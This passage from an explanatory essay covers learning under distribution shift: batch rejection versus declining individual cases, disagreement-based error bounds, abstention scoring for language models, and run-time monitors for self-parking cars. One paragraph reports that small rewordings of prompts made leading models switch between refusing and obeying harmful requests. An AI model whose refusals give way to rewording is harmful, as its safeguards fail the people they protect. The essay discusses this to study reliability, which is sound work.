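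Rejecting a whole batch is crude when only a few cases in it are strange. A related kind of learner declines individual cases instead. It must decline only a small share of cases like those in training and answer only a small share of new cases wrongly, but it can decline as many new cases as it needs to. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that an efficient learner that rejects batches can always be converted into an efficient one that declines individual cases, if neither relies on assumptions about the training inputs. Whenever the batch learner rejects, it has detected some difference between old and new cases. The conversion uses these differences to divide the inputs into regions, and the resulting learner declines cases in regions where new cases greatly outnumber old ones.

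Declining single cases without such assumptions is believed to be intractable, even for rules that divide the inputs with a flat boundary, so this equivalence implies that checking batches is intractable too. For flat boundaries, Klivans and colleagues found that one way around this is to let the learner choose inputs and get their labels before it receives the new batch. In the clinic, that would mean trying a dose of 5 instead of waiting for a record of one.

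Stavropoulos tightened the guarantee. Earlier bounds on the new error added three terms: the lowest training error in the class, a measure of how far the new inputs differ from the old, and λ, the lowest combined error of any one rule on the old and new cases. The new training objective removes the first term. If the best rule is wrong on 5% of both the old and the new cases, and the inputs haven't changed, λ is 10% and the bound falls from about 15% to about 10%. The hospital still can't calculate the bound from unlabelled records alone, because it includes λ.

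### Searching for a rule that disagrees

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, take a trained network and train a second, simpler classifier, the *critic*, to agree with it on old cases and disagree with it as much as possible on new ones. This method searches for disagreement, whereas the experiments with random seeds found only what retraining happened to produce.

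The *disagreement discrepancy* is the share of new cases on which the two classifiers disagree, minus the share of old cases on which they do. If we put the intended rule in the critic's place, the discrepancy is exactly the amount by which the network's error rises on the new cases. So if the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as the intended rule's,

new error ≤ old error + critic's discrepancy + allowance for sampling.

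Suppose a network is wrong on 5% of old cases, and the best critic disagrees with it on 2% of old cases and 20% of new ones. Its error on new cases is then at most 5% + (20% − 2%) = 23%, plus the allowance. With 10,000 cases of each kind and 99% confidence, the allowance is 3.4 percentage points. With only 68 new cases, as in one of their smaller tests, it would be at least 18 points.

The method assumes that the intended rule makes the network look no worse than the critic does. Nobody can check this in general without labels, but Rosenfeld and Garg argue that it is reasonable because the critic, unlike the intended rule, is chosen to make the network look bad. They also predicted that the assumption would be less likely to hold for *domain-adversarial* training methods. These methods deliberately make old and new cases look alike inside the network, which makes it harder for a critic to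 treat them differently.

They tested the method on 11 image datasets and compared it with methods that estimate the new error without bounding it. The table includes the most cautious of those estimates and two versions of the critic, one that uses only the network's final scores and one that uses the larger set of features from which the network calculates those scores.

| Method | Average gap from the true error | True error within the limit | Same, after domain-adversarial training |
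|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier estimate (ATC) | 7 points | 30% of tests | 18% |
| Critic using final scores | 15 points | 99% | 75% |
| Critic using all features | 28 points | 100% | 100% |

The critic's limits were much safer than the earlier estimates, but also much looser. Knowing that a network's error is below 40% may not help a hospital much if the true figure is 12%.

### Far from the data but already settled

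Rocha and colleagues built an example in which distance from the training data and disagreement among several trained copies are both misleading signals of when a system should decline a case. The system had to predict sin(*x*² + *y*²), which depends only on a point's distance from the centre and repeats as that distance grows. The training set had 1,200 points at distances from 1 to 2.2, and the queries were at distances from 2.2 to 4.

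The sine of a number doesn't change when the number increases by 2π, or about 6.28. At a distance of 3, *x*² + *y*² is 9. Subtracting 2π gives 2.72, the value at a distance of 1.65, which is well inside the training range. Anyone who knows that the pattern repeats can therefore work out the answer at 3 from the data. At a distance of 2.5, the value is 6.25, and no whole number of repeats brings it into the training range, so the data leave the answer open even though this query is nearer. Someone who knows that the pattern repeats could work out the answers to 56.3% of the queries from the data.

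An *ensemble* of six neural networks, whose disagreement was meant to indicate uncertainty, had an average error of 4.43 on the settled queries and 4.21 on the open ones, although the true value always lies between −1 and 1. The networks differed from each other by less than a quarter of their error, so their disagreement understated the error on both groups. They also disagreed more on the settled queries. These were further from the training data on average, so a system that declined distant queries would have wrongly declined many of the settled ones.

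A program that searched for a formula did much better. It recovered sin(*x*² + *y*²) from the training points and was correct on the settled queries to about 16 decimal places. But Rocha and colleagues had given it a fixed list of operations to combine, including sine. When they removed sine, the program returned a wrong formula without a warning. The only clue was that the formula fitted the training points rather badly. The program's success is therefore evidence that a learner can find the right rule when its class contains that rule, but not that it can find the right class.

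The 56.3% also depends on how much of the formula one trusts. It counts the queries that are settled if one relies only on the repetition, and it would rise to 100% if one trusted the whole formula and fall to 0% if one trusted none of it. The percentage comes from one artificial function, so it does not apply to other tasks. Still, the example shows that a case can be far from the data and answerable.

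### Can a language model learn when to decline?

A language model can decline to answer by writing "I don't know", but it has to learn when to do so, and what it learns may also generalise badly. Levy and Perl cite a finding by Stanovsky and colleagues that small changes in the wording or format of a prompt made leading models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time. Although refusing a harmful request isn't the same as admitting ignorance, the finding is a reason not to assume that a model that declines one version of a question will decline another.

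Scoring can also discourage abstention. According to Rocha and colleagues, a test that requires an answer scores declining the same as a wrong answer. If a model guesses on four-option questions it can't answer reliably, it gets about 25 of every 100 right, while a model that declines gets none. Developers who choose between models by this score will tend to choose the model that guesses.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses *c* points and declining earns nothing, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds

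*c*/(1 + *c*).

With a penalty of three points for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is at least 75% sure. This rule works only if the model's confidence is accurate, and confidence tends to be least accurate on unfamiliar cases. In 88% of the shifts in Rosenfeld and Garg's image tests, networks trained without domain-adversarial methods were less accurate on new cases than their average confidence implied, even after the researchers had adjusted that confidence to match accuracy on old cases. Language models may behave differently, but a developer would have to test that on the new cases.

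### Watching the operating conditions

A *run-time monitor* checks the conditions around a system while it is working. If they leave the operational design domain, the monitor can trigger a fallback, such as slowing down and stopping somewhere safe. The certificate that Levy and Perl propose covers only the range of conditions in the tests, so it relies on such a monitor.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, designed a monitor for a self-parking car. They started from a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian hidden behind an object, and worked backwards to the conditions that could contribute to it. They then gave each condition measurable limits, dividing fog, for example, into five grades by visibility, from more than 1,610 metres down to less than 60. While the car is moving, a network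 of probabilities combines the current measurements with what the engineers know about the data and the object detector. It estimates how likely the detector is to work correctly and how uncertain that estimate is.

This is more informative than a simple alarm at the boundary, but the boundary may itself be learned. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance refine their limits by fitting a decision tree to simulated drives. Two of the resulting rules cover a car travelling faster than about 57 km/h in heavy rain. If the rules measure fog by visibility in metres, as the list of limits does, they place the car inside its operating domain when visibility is below about 2,600 metres and outside it when visibility is better, which seems backwards. This may be an accident of the simulated drives, in which case the monitor has the same weakness as the detector it is supposed to check.

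Monitors can respond only to what they measure. One that tracks light, rain, fog and speed will accept a dry, bright car park with a child in an unusual costume, even if the detector has never learned to recognise such a child. Waymo's software had similar trouble with freeway construction zones.

False alarms add up as well. Suppose one case in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 99% of dangerous cases but also raises an alarm on 1% of safe ones. In ten million cases, the monitor catches 990 of the 1,000 dangerous ones and raises 99,990 false alarms. Only about one alarm in a hundred is real, and people who deal with these alarms all day may stop taking them seriously.

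### What declining costs

A machine sold as able to add any two numbers below 1,000 falls short of that claim if it declines 568 + 57. The customer is still better off than if it had wrongly answered 615, because they know to do the sum another way. Abstention usually turns a hidden failure into a visible one, which someone can often deal with before it does harm.

How often a system should decline depends on the costs. If a wrong answer costs $1,000 and passing a case to a person costs $5, declining is cheaper whenever the chance of an error is above 0.5%. But that assumes the person is always right, and the remote worker who answered the car in Austin was wrong. If the person is wrong 2% of the time, passing a case to them costs $25 on average, and the system should answer unless its own chance of error is above 2.5%.

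A distribution shift also tends to make a system decline many cases at once, which can create a backlog like the one during San Francisco's power cut.

For some systems, declining to give an answer is itself dangerous. If an emergency braking system gives no answer about whether a pedestrian is ahead, it does not brake unless its designers made braking the fallback. If they did, unnecessary braking on a fast road could cause a collision from behind.

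Balcan and colleagues note that a learner that always declines to answer is never wrong, but such a learner is useless. A claim about a system that can decline should therefore state how often it answers as well as how often its answers are right.
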